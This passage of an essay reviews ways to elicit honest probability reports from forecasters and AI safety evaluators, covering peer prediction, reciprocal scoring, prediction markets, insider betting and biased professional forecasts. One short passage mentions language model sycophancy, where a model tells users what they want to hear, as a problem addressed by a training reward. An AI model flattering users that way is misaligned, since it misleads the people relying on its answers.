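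The first evaluator reports only her result. The payer uses it to calculate the probability that the second evaluator will report a positive result, then scores that probability against the second evaluator's report using the $100 quadratic rule. If the first evaluator gets a positive result but reports a negative one, the payer will use 26.8% instead of the correct 37.5%, which costs her $1.15 on average. She should therefore report the positive result, even though the second evaluator will probably disagree. In the earlier example, a reputation for correct verdicts gave her the opposite incentive.

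The payer has to know how the two results are related, which requires a good estimate of how common the danger is and how reliable the tests are. The evaluators can also earn more by skipping the tests. Each earns $92.82 if both always report a negative result without testing, compared with an average of $79.24 if both test carefully and report honestly. Neither gains by changing alone, so always reporting a negative result without testing is an equilibrium.

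Real players can find such equilibria. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction in a repeated online game. Players paid this way learned to coordinate on reports that revealed nothing about their private information, while most players without peer-prediction payments were consistently truthful. The payments therefore reduced honesty in a setting where people had little reason to lie.

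In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy for cases where people answer many similar questions. It pays two people according to how often they agree on the same question, minus how often one person's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. Evaluators who always say "negative" agree every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Honest evaluators in the example agree 62.5% of the time on the same model and 58% of the time on different models, so they earn 4.5 cents for every dollar at stake. Shnayder and colleagues later extended the idea to questions with more than two answers.

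This method suits raters, who may label hundreds of similar replies in a day, but it would be hard to use for a single question about a catastrophe this century. It also doesn't guarantee careful work, because two raters who always prefer the longer reply will agree far more often than chance without reading either reply.

### Language models as the reference

Evaluators often report in words, and a payer can't easily calculate how one written report should change the probability of another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a language model to estimate this. The method scores answers from AI models, but the same calculation could apply to written reports from people. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. A third model reads both models' answers to some earlier questions, then estimates how likely the target's answer is with and without seeing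 the source's. The source's score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 20% to 30%, the source scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's formula as a training reward to discourage language models from telling users what they want to hear. It applies the formula to groups of 64 responses, although Prelec's proof is for an infinitely large group. It also keeps predictions away from 0% and 100%, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

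A language model could make scoring human evaluators cheaper, but it would create new ways to cheat. An evaluator with access to the same model could try several versions of her report and submit the one it scored highest. If two evaluators drafted their reports with the same AI system, their reports could predict each other well because they shared the system's mistakes.

### Reciprocal scoring

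Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question well and report what it finds, she should do the same.

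This again depends on what she expects of others. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after careful modelling. Each is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of the three always works carefully, the other two can match that person's answer only by working carefully too, assuming that careful people reach the same answer.

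In the formal version of the argument, forecasters report what their own research shows. This assumes they start with no idea which values are more likely, and a public estimate changes the conclusion. The economist described earlier sees a public growth estimate of 2%, finds 4% in her own research and believes 3%. She expects her rivals' research to point to 3% on average, so if they are honest, their forecasts should average 2.5%, and she reports that to match them. If they reason the same way, she should go down to 2.25%, and so on until everyone repeats the public 2%.

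This slide can stop if forecasters care about being right for its own sake as well as about the prize, as Karger and colleagues assume they do. If the economist and her rivals all give the two motives equal weight, she reports about 2.7%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases for the end of that month. One group competed for $100 prizes for the best Brier scores. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters. In a control group, the organisers awarded the same prizes at random.

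The reciprocal group's forecasts were about as accurate as the Brier group's. Median error was 0.18 standard deviations lower than the control group's under reciprocal scoring and 0.19 lower under Brier scoring. On a second measure, which also covered how well people judged their own uncertainty, the reciprocal group beat the control group but did slightly worse than the Brier group. However, the superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy, on questions that would resolve within weeks. The experiment shows that people can be accurate when they try to match a panel that has a good reason to be accurate, but it didn't test what happens when neither the forecasters nor the panel expect the answer to become known.

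A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020, but the organisers were paying them to agree. Their forecasts of total deaths were also too low. The median forecast for 2020 without new policies was about 280,000 deaths, and the true figure was almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had already recorded almost 317,000 deaths by late September.

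The participants had been chosen for their records and motivation, but in an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, with an average difference of about 15%. The other 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with such methods for questions with slow feedback. A large tournament on existential risk later used reciprocal scoring.

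### The lone dissenter

The main objection to all these payments is that they can penalize someone who is right for reasons nobody else knows. The simplest case is paying people to match one another's answers. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen in which such payments elicit only common knowledge. The Noisy Channel's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) describes a related problem. People can misjudge what others think and bet on that mistaken view, so the result may not reflect what anyone believes.

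The Bayesian truth serum protects a minority better than simple agreement does, as the panel example showed. But it protects a dissenter only if she takes her own opinion as a sign that others share it. Suppose one member of a panel of fifty has seen a private test log and knows that nobody else has. The others expect 5% of the panel to call the model dangerous. If she alone does so, she scores ln(0.02/0.05), or about −0.92, whereas she would score about 0.05 by calling it safe.

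Peer prediction has the same weakness. A first evaluator who gets a positive result earns more by reporting it because her result makes a positive result from the second evaluator more likely. But if she discovers the danger with a new method that doesn't help predict what the second test will find, she still expects a positive result from the second evaluator 30% of the time, and she earns about 46 cents less by reporting the danger than by keeping quiet.

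Karger and colleagues reply that information rarely stays private in a large tournament. Suppose a forecaster finds an obscure article and thinks each of the fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too. The chance they all miss it is 0.5%, so she should use the article. Karger and colleagues also argue that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, so they have little reason to imitate it.

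The reply is convincing for public evidence that takes effort to find. It is weaker for small panels, since a team of twelve would miss the article 28% of the time. It fails when the evidence is confidential, because another team may have almost no chance of finding it, however large the team is. Safety evaluators often rely on confidential evidence, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A developer could give both teams the evidence before they forecast, or give a second evaluator the same access and methods as the first. The second evaluator's result would then depend on the same danger, and the first would again have a financial reason to report it.

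## Markets and tournaments with real money, play money and rankings

A prediction market can reward a lone dissenter, because traders profit by being right when others are wrong. Markets and forecasting tournaments also provide much of the evidence on whether people forecast better for money, for a high ranking or out of interest.

In these markets, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability. Someone who believes the probability is 40% expects to gain by buying at that price, and someone who believes it is 20% expects to gain by selling, so the price settles where people want to buy as many contracts as others want to sell.

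A market price combines the bets of many traders and is not any one trader's report. A purchase at 30 cents suggests that the buyer puts the chance above 30%, but not whether she puts it at 35% or 90%, and the amount she buys depends on her wealth and caution as well as her belief. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that a price may reveal little even about traders' average belief. If all traders have the same budget and spend it on whichever side they think is underpriced, a price of 30 cents means that 30% of them believe the chance is above 30%. Their average belief could then be anywhere from 9% to 51%. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that under other plausible assumptions the price is close to the average belief.

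An accurate market price is weak evidence that the individual traders were honest. Some may bet out of loyalty or to mislead others, and the price can still be accurate if better-informed people trade against them.

### Real money against play money

Economists have often said that markets are accurate because traders risk their own money. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money market called NewsFutures, challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to bet on this claim. Wolfers staked a bottle of California wine against a French one, as Servan-Schreiber recalls in a column in Jewish World Review.

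Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared NewsFutures, a play-money market, with TradeSports, an Irish betting exchange, on 208 American football games. Each TradeSports contract attracted $7,530 in trades on average. NewsFutures traders couldn't lose real money, but those with the most play money could use it to bid for a few prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The researchers recorded the last price on each site before noon on game day.

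The researchers' reported scores work out to an average Brier score of about 0.219 for both markets, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. When the researchers entered the market prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th after fourteen weeks.

Play-money traders can copy prices from people who have risked real money, in which case the real money is partly responsible for the accuracy of both markets. Prices on NewsFutures (play money) and TradeSports (real money) differed by an average of 3.4 percentage points, so NewsFutures traders were not simply copying TradeSports. But both groups could see bookmakers' odds and read about the teams every day. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledge that large betting markets already encouraged people to gather information about football, and they see little reason for traders to have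 misreported their views, except perhaps loyalty to a team.

Football may be a poor test of the effect of incentives, because public information is enough to make a fairly good forecast. The average of the contestants' own forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.227, a little worse than the markets' scores. *Prediction Without Markets* found that polls and simple statistical models came close to markets in forecasting sports results and film revenues. Few questions about an unreleased AI model have that much public evidence.

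For *An Empirical Investigation of the Forecast Accuracy of Play-Money Prediction Markets* (2008), Slamka, Luckner and colleagues ran a play-money market on the 2006 football World Cup. More than 1,500 registered traders competed for places in a ranking and a small chance of a prize. The market's favourite won 38 of the 64 matches, while the outcomes that two German bookmakers thought most likely occurred in 37 and 43. None of these differences was statistically significant, but 64 matches are too few to rule out a substantial difference. Counting correct favourites also ignores the probabilities, so a forecaster who gives the winner 51% scores the same as one who gives it 95%.

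Slamka and colleagues cite a 2006 comparison by Rosenbloom and Notz in which real-money markets were more accurate than play-money markets on non-sports events. One possible reason is that traders need more encouragement to research questions they wouldn't read about anyway. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, also describe the earlier findings as divergent.

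In all these comparisons, traders chose their own market, so a difference in accuracy could come from the traders rather than the money. For example, a site that takes deposits by credit card may attract different people from one that is free to join. Real money could also have two effects that cancel out. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that it encourages research but gives more weight to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting. In a play-money market, people mostly become rich by forecasting well.

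Stefan Luckner and Christof Weinhardt avoided some of these problems in an experiment during the same World Cup. They paid one group of traders a fixed amount, a second according to rank, and a third in proportion to the value of their holdings. Paying for performance did not reliably improve accuracy, although the group paid by rank produced the best predictions. This result can be reconciled with the theory that contests encourage exaggeration, because when a trader in a market exaggerates to win a prize, others can profit by trading against her. Nobody can do this when forecasters only submit reports.

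### Manifold, Metaculus and the new exchanges

Traders exchanged about $7 billion in 2024 on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). Kalshi, an American exchange, also uses real money. Manifold runs mainly on play money. Metaculus has no trading, and its users instead state probabilities and earn points for accuracy.

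Markets with more money at stake have not been clearly more accurate. On Manifold, a play-money market, events priced near 40% have happened about 40% of the time. In one comparison of forecasts for the 2022 US midterm elections, Manifold did better than the traditional markets. In another comparison, its Brier scores were slightly worse than those of Metaculus, where people forecast for points. On economic questions, Klement's *Can prediction markets predict?* describes Kalshi's forecasts as unbiased and informative but not necessarily better than surveys of economists or forecasts from financial markets.

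The platforms differ in their users, rules and questions as well as their rewards, so these results can't isolate the effect of money. Users can also see the forecasts on other platforms. If Manifold traders adjust their bets after looking at Polymarket or Metaculus, that alone may explain similar accuracy.

Manifold also mixes all three kinds of incentive. During the period Rasooly and Rozzi studied, users could convert winnings into charitable donations at 100 units of play money to the dollar. The site ranked them by monthly earnings and showed them their own Brier scores. One successful trader called doing well there "somewhat of a badge of honour" and also mentioned giving to charity. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the conversion rate by a factor of ten, users rushed to donate at the old rate, and the number of donations to the most popular charity rose more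 than a hundredfold in a week. So users cared what their play money was worth, but this doesn't show that being able to donate it made them trade more honestly.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that people will forecast well without being paid for accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock with colleagues. The project took part in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Its volunteers answered questions about world politics and economics for a modest flat payment. Leaderboards displayed their Brier scores, and the most accurate volunteers became "superforecasters" and joined elite teams.

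The project could assign people to different methods at random, which the comparisons of public markets could not do. In a 2017 paper, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared forecasters who traded in a market with forecasters who stated probabilities and could update them. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the result away from 50%, the stated probabilities beat the market, especially when forecasters worked in teams.

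Market traders in the project also used play money, so the experiment compared two ways of collecting forecasts and did not test the effect of real money. It does show that an organisation can get good forecasts by asking people for them directly, without setting up a market. Asking directly also helps anyone studying honesty, because each forecast comes from a named person whom the organisation can question about it.

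Recruiting good forecasters may matter more than choosing between markets and team polls. *Crowd Prediction Systems* compared small groups of elite forecasters with larger groups of ordinary ones, using both methods. The elite groups were more accurate, but markets and polls performed about equally well.

Welton Chang and colleagues used the same project to study how accountability affects forecasters. They told some forecasters that they would be judged on how accurate they were, some on how well they reasoned, and some on both. All three groups did better than forecasters who were not held accountable. Accountability for accuracy improved forecasts more than accountability for reasoning did, and its advantage grew over time. But people who were accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others, and combining the two kept much of both benefits.

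Safety evaluators can rarely be held accountable for accuracy, but a developer or regulator can review their reasoning, and Chang's results suggest this is better than no accountability. However, the project's volunteers had little to gain from any particular answer. A leaderboard that motivates a volunteer to research a foreign election may not persuade an evaluator to publish a probability that could lose her a client.

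### When employees forecast for their own company

Company prediction markets come closer to that situation, because the traders work for the organisation whose prospects they are judging. Slamka and colleagues note that an early Hewlett-Packard market on product sales beat the official forecast in six of eight cases. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz later studied markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company, and found that these also generally beat the forecasts of the companies' own experts.

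At Google, though, prices were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found in earlier work with Wolfers that this optimism was stronger among new employees and on days when Google's share price was rising. More experienced traders tended to bet against it, and the optimism declined over time.

Employees might have been optimistic because they believed in their projects, or because they wanted to look loyal. The link with the share price suggests that the optimism came from their mood, since a rising share price gives employees no obvious new reason to look loyal. If so, many of the biased trades were honest, and a stronger reward for honesty would not have corrected them. The experienced traders did correct some of the bias, because the market let them profit from other people's optimism.

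An AI company could run such a market on questions like whether its next model will pass a dangerous-capability threshold. Some respondents to Anthropic's survey had to defend awkward numbers in follow-up conversations, but if trading were anonymous, a sceptical employee could move the price without having to do that. The company would need a resolution rule that its managers couldn't manipulate, and enough traders outside the team that built the model to offset that team's optimism.

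Anyone running a prediction market would have to watch for traders who can change the outcome, a problem Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed in 2007. An employee who has bet that a product will miss its launch date can help delay it. In a market on safety tests, an engineer who has bet that a model will pass could leave out a difficult test.

### Trading to move the price

A trader may also want a false price because of what it leads other people to believe. Politicians have bet on themselves to seem more likely to win, and an AI developer might want the public to see a low probability that its model will cause harm.

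Moving the price can cost very little in a small market. Manifold sets its prices with an automated trader that holds a stock of "yes" shares and a stock of "no" shares. The price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total. In the simplest version, each purchase changes the two stocks but leaves their product the same. Suppose there are 1,000 of each, so the price is 50%. Someone who spends 105.5 units of play money receives about 201 "yes" shares and moves the price to 55%. If the true probability is 50%, her shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so her expected loss is 5 units, or five cents at Manifold's old charity rate.

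Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether such changes last. They chose 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, where a five-point move would cost no more than $2 at the charity rate. They bet on "yes" in a randomly chosen group, on "no" in another, and left the rest alone. Their bets opened a gap of ten percentage points between the average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

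Other traders only partly corrected the distortion. One explanation in the paper is that a trader who sees a price jump to 55% may assume that somebody has new information and raise her own estimate. Prices recovered further in markets with more traders. They also seemed to recover further when the same question appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders an independent forecast to compare with the price, though that difference was only borderline significant.

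Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with real money in 110 markets while Manifold briefly offered trading in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They spent about $16 per bet to move prices by four points. The resulting price gap shrank, perhaps faster than before, but remained on every day they measured.

Earlier researchers were more reassuring about manipulation. Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks in the 1990s and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the odds returned to normal within roughly 20 minutes. But racing odds have little time to drift before the result is known. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in an election market in 2000 and concluded that attempts to manipulate prices had no lasting effect, though with so few bets they could easily have missed one. Laboratory results conflict. Robin Hanson and colleagues found that traders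 paid to distort prices did not make them less accurate, while Cary Deck and colleagues found that determined manipulators could mislead people who relied on the market.

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea have argued that manipulators can improve a market's accuracy, because the easy profits they offer attract more informed traders. This is plausible for a presidential election, but almost everyone with relevant evidence about an unreleased AI model may work for the developer or be bound by a confidentiality agreement, so there may be nobody able to collect those profits. When the Pentagon planned a market on Middle Eastern politics in 2003, the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulation in a market with few participants could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm".

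Markets on distant events are probably even easier to manipulate. Someone who sees that a contract on an AI disaster by 2050 is mispriced has to tie up money for decades to profit from the error, and most people have better uses for the money. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would resolve after 2025 partly because markets on distant events are easier to manipulate.

### AI company staff who bet

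In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who, a senior executive said, had used confidential company information "in connection with external prediction markets". A spokesperson said that company policy forbids using such information for personal gain, including in these markets. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites a count of 77 suspicious positions, in 60 accounts, on events involving the company, though nobody has proved that insiders held them.

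Bets based on inside information can involve large sums. US authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a security engineer at Google, in May 2026. Prosecutors allege that he used unpublished data to bet on which people would top Google's annual list of popular searches. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* puts the alleged winnings at more than $1.2 million and describes him as a former employee. His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

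As far as the reports show, these people were not supervising anything when they bet. An auditor would be a closer parallel to someone who supervises AI. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that an employee of the accounting firm KPMG faces charges over bets on companies the firm audits.

Exchanges have begun to police insider trading. Kalshi fined an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and had opened 200 investigations in a year, Fortune (2026) reported. Kalshi noticed the editor partly because he won almost all his bets on unlikely outcomes. It has since announced that traders in some sensitive markets must disclose where they work, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). A safety evaluator who made one bet on one model would leave no such pattern of wins, so an exchange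 would probably have to rely on disclosure or a tip.

### Should a supervisor bet on what she supervises?

A serious argument for allowing insider trading is that insiders often know the most, and their trades bring prices closer to the truth. Gizmodo notes that the exchanges have courted people with inside information because their bets provide a "signal". A market can also pay far more than the scoring rules discussed earlier. If an evaluator could win thousands of dollars by acting on her real belief, the money might outweigh a client's displeasure.

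A prediction market would pay a supervisor for her trades, not for her report. Suppose she believes there is a 10% chance that a model will cause a serious incident, and contracts that pay $1 if it does cost 5 cents. If she publishes her report before buying, the price may rise to 10 cents, and she can no longer expect to profit, so she has a reason to keep quiet until she has bought. If she needs a week to buy the contracts without moving the price, the public gets her warning a week late.

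Suppose she buys 1,000 contracts for $50 and then publishes her probability report. If readers believe it and the price moves to match, she can sell the contracts for $100 after an honest report of 10%, or for $300 after a false report of 30%. If she had bet against an incident instead, she would gain by reporting too little risk, so a payment meant to reward accuracy would reward her for misreporting in whichever direction suited her position.

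The developer could require her to hold the contracts until the question resolves. Her profit would then depend on the event rather than the price after publication, which removes the incentive to exaggerate for a quick sale. She would still have a reason to delay her warning. She would also receive $1,000 if the incident happened and nothing if it didn't, which is a bad incentive for a safety evaluator who might be able to prevent it. Her report would be harder to interpret too, since a cautious person may use it to hedge her bet.

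Supervisors should therefore not trade in public markets on the systems they supervise, or pass information to people who do. The ban should cover bets that a model will prove safe as well as bets that it will fail, and should last until their confidential information is public or out of date.

Developers can still pay an evaluator for predicting the results of a second team's tests. Unlike a trader, she would have no position to sell and nothing to gain by delaying publication. Several evaluators with the same access could also trade with play money in a closed market before writing their reports. With so few traders, the price would be easy to distort, so each evaluator should record her own probability before seeing the price.

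## Records of professional forecasters and advisers

Meteorologists, economists and doctors mostly earn salaries or fees instead of payments for accuracy, and they keep their jobs by satisfying viewers, clients or patients. Their forecasts often err in a consistent direction. These forecasters may not be reporting what they believe, or they may sincerely believe something wrong, and only some of the records help to distinguish the two.

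### Rain and asymmetric blame

The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked thousands of these forecasts and found them very well calibrated. The forecasters quickly learned how each forecast turned out, the service scored them routinely, and they earned the same whether they predicted rain or sunshine.

The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, did worse. Bickel and Kim checked its forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008). Its near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 30% or above 90%. Overall, the channel predicted too much rain, especially from April to September. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it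 rained only about 5% of the time.

Silver's explanation is asymmetric blame, which means that people blame a forecaster more for one kind of error than for the other. Viewers whose picnic is rained on after a dry forecast are angry, while those who carry an umbrella for nothing hardly notice. Suppose a forecaster who believes p and reports r suffers blame of k(1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it doesn't. If k is 1, this is the Brier score, and she should be honest. In general, her blame is lowest on average when

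r/(1 − r) = k × p/(1 − p)

If viewers mind a missed shower k times as much as an equally large error in the other direction, the odds of rain a weather forecaster reports are k times the odds she believes. For her to report a 20% chance of rain when she believes it is 5%, k would have to be 4.75.

However, the same k would turn a 50% chance of rain into a forecast of 83%, but the channel's forecasts in that range were accurate. Perhaps viewers blame a forecaster for rain only if the forecast sounded like a promise of dry weather. A forecaster who says 50% has already warned them and doesn't need to exaggerate. If safety evaluators face this kind of blame, it will most distort their reports of small probabilities, which are often the ones that matter in their work.

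Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, attribute the channel's performance to its policies and tools, including a practice of avoiding forecasts of 50%, which means that a forecaster who believes 50% has to report something else. One of the channel's meteorologists also told Silver that the channel would probably be in trouble if its forecasts had no bias towards rain. Both are evidence against the possibility that the meteorologists sincerely expected too much rain.

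Selling forecasts doesn't have to make them worse. The published version of the comparison (2011) covers almost 13 million forecasts from the Weather Service and two commercial providers, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. The Weather Service was best one day ahead, but CustomWeather was better at two and three days. The Weather Service's forecasts for three days ahead understated the chance of rain by about six percentage points on average. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, found no clear "best" forecaster among the Weather Service and the major local media in Oklahoma City.

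### What doctors believe and what they tell patients

Doctors have told researchers that they would deliberately give some patients a different survival estimate from the one they believed. In 2001 the physicians Elizabeth Lamont and Nicholas Christakis published a study of cancer patients entering hospice care in Chicago. They asked each patient's doctor how long the patient would probably live, and what the doctor would say if the patient insisted on an estimate. The doctors would have given 37% of the patients the estimate they believed, 23% no estimate, and 40% a different estimate. Most of the different estimates were longer than the doctor believed the patient would live.

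The doctors stated both the number they believed and the number they expected to tell patients, so the researchers did not have to infer beliefs from a pattern of errors. However, the doctors may have told patients something different in practice.

The doctors' deliberate overstatement was smaller than the error in their beliefs. The median patient lived 26 days. The doctors' own median estimate was 75 days, and the median they would have told patients was 90. If they had told patients what they believed, the typical estimate would still have been almost three times too long.

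Christakis and Lamont found that doctors' predictions were less accurate the longer they had known the patient. Attachment may bias what a doctor believes as well as what the doctor says. An evaluator who spends months working alongside a developer's staff could form biased beliefs in the same way, and a promise to report honestly would not correct them.

Doctors don't usually earn more by giving longer survival estimates. Many probably want to be kind or preserve hope, so intrinsic motives can also discourage honest reports.

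### Economists who stand apart

Economists who publish forecasts under their own names can win attention by being right when everyone else is wrong. *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that collects forecasts, holds an annual dinner to honour the most accurate forecaster. Newspapers profile the winners of similar surveys and rarely mention the worst performers. As in the contests described earlier, this gives forecasters a reason to publish forecasts that differ from the consensus.

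Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, examined 1,197 of the newsletter's forecasts of US economic growth from 1976 to 1995. They expected independent consultants to care most about publicity, and economists at industrial companies to care most about accuracy because their employers use the forecasts for planning. The consultants' forecasts differed from the consensus (the average forecast) by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 points for those from industrial companies.

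Firms that departed from the consensus usually lost accuracy by doing so. Of the 38 firms that forecast most regularly, only one was more accurate than the consensus over the whole period, although the newsletter published the consensus every month and anyone could have copied it.

The consultants might have trusted their own analysis too much. Laster and colleagues cannot rule this out, since overconfident people may be more likely to become independent consultants. They found little sign that any industry's forecasters consistently leaned high or low. By contrast, they cite 1990 work by Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito could not tell whether those forecasters were deliberately skewing their forecasts or engaging in wishful thinking.

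In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), the economist Owen Lamont found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. An early version of the research used *Business Week*'s annual survey from 1971 to 1992. Every ten years of experience moved a growth forecast another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, but 11 who founded firms named after themselves moved much further from the consensus.

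Lifelong overconfidence cannot explain why forecasters changed after founding a firm. But they may have founded it because they had become more confident, so even this evidence doesn't prove that they reported numbers they didn't believe.

*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* shows that standard tests can rarely distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers errors in one direction slightly worse. For example, a company economist who fears overproduction might forecast 2% growth while expecting 2.5%. It would be harsh to call this dishonest if her employer wants a cautious planning figure. Readers can't tell from a single growth number whether she means it as an average or a cautious guess, but a probability report is less ambiguous in this respect.

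### Does anonymity help?

If forecasters exaggerate for publicity, they should stop when nobody can identify them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a survey that doesn't name the forecaster behind each number. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) reports that its results contradict Lamont's. It attributes this to a difference in method between the two surveys and suggests a theory of forecasting that could explain both sets of results.

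Later evidence suggests that the anonymous forecasts are not fully honest either. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that participants in the Philadelphia survey give too little weight to information everyone has. Suppose two forecasters revised their growth forecasts by the same amount, but the first had started one percentage point below the last published average and the second had started level with it. Relative to their new forecasts, growth turned out about 0.6 points higher for the first than for the second. The first would have been more accurate if she had moved further towards the average.

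Anonymity may fail to make forecasts honest because forecasters don't prepare a separate number for an anonymous survey. The European Central Bank asked participants in its own anonymous survey whether they made a new forecast for it. More than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they sent their latest existing one. If a forecaster has already exaggerated that forecast to impress clients, the survey receives the exaggerated number.

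To test whether overconfidence could explain the pattern, Gemmi and Valchev applied the same analysis to the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it keeps private for about five years. Most of these forecasts didn't show the bias. The researchers also found that survey participants neglected the published average more than the latest economic data, as they would if they wanted to differ from one another.

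This is good evidence that forecasters shade their reports, but it doesn't rule out overconfidence as an explanation. The Federal Reserve's economists produce their forecasts together, so discussion with colleagues may correct one person's excessive faith in a private theory. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* also reports that people who don't call themselves professional forecasters, and who presumably have less to gain from publicity, tend to revise their forecasts too far.

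Gemmi and Valchev estimate that forecasters' real beliefs about growth were less than half as dispersed as the numbers they reported. Their model assumes that forecasters' beliefs are rational, so it treats any overconfidence as deliberate exaggeration and probably overstates how dishonest the forecasters were.

Some biases have no obvious professional reward. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* quotes research by Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert on a *Wall Street Journal* survey, in which forecasters affiliated with the Republican Party predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth when a Republican was president. These forecasters already had a professional reason to be accurate, unlike the survey respondents who stopped favouring their party when offered a few cents for correct answers, so they may well have believed their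 forecasts.

### Stock analysts and the rewards for optimism

Stock analysts have a clear reason to forecast too high, whereas economists who want attention can err in either direction. Brokerages earn fees by selling new shares for companies and commissions when investors trade, and optimistic forecasts help with both. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) used the earnings forecasts of about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000 to study who moved to or from the ten most prestigious brokerages.

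The most accurate tenth of analysts were about 41% more likely than other analysts to move up to one of those brokerages, while the least accurate tenth were about 62% more likely to move down. But at the same level of accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Fewer than 3% of analysts at other brokerages moved up in a typical year, so even the most optimistic usually stayed where they were.

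Poor accuracy hurt analysts less when they covered more companies whose shares their own brokerage had brought to market. It also mattered less during the stock boom of the late 1990s. Being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's yearly chance of moving down by about eight percentage points before 1996, but by fewer than five from 1996 to 2000.

These results show what brokerages rewarded, but every forecast could still have been honest if brokerages promoted natural optimists. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* provides a better test of honesty by comparing forecasts from the same people. Analysts who cover banks start the year with relatively high earnings forecasts for banks that might hire them, and end it with relatively low ones, which the banks can more easily beat. They don't do this for banks that are unlikely to hire them. A generally optimistic analyst would start high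 for both groups and have no reason to end low for only one.

Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts gave their own information too much weight on average, particularly when it was more favourable than the consensus. When it was less favourable, they overweighted it less and sometimes gave it too little weight. Simple overconfidence doesn't explain this difference, because it would lead analysts to exaggerate bad news as much as good news, but wishful thinking could.

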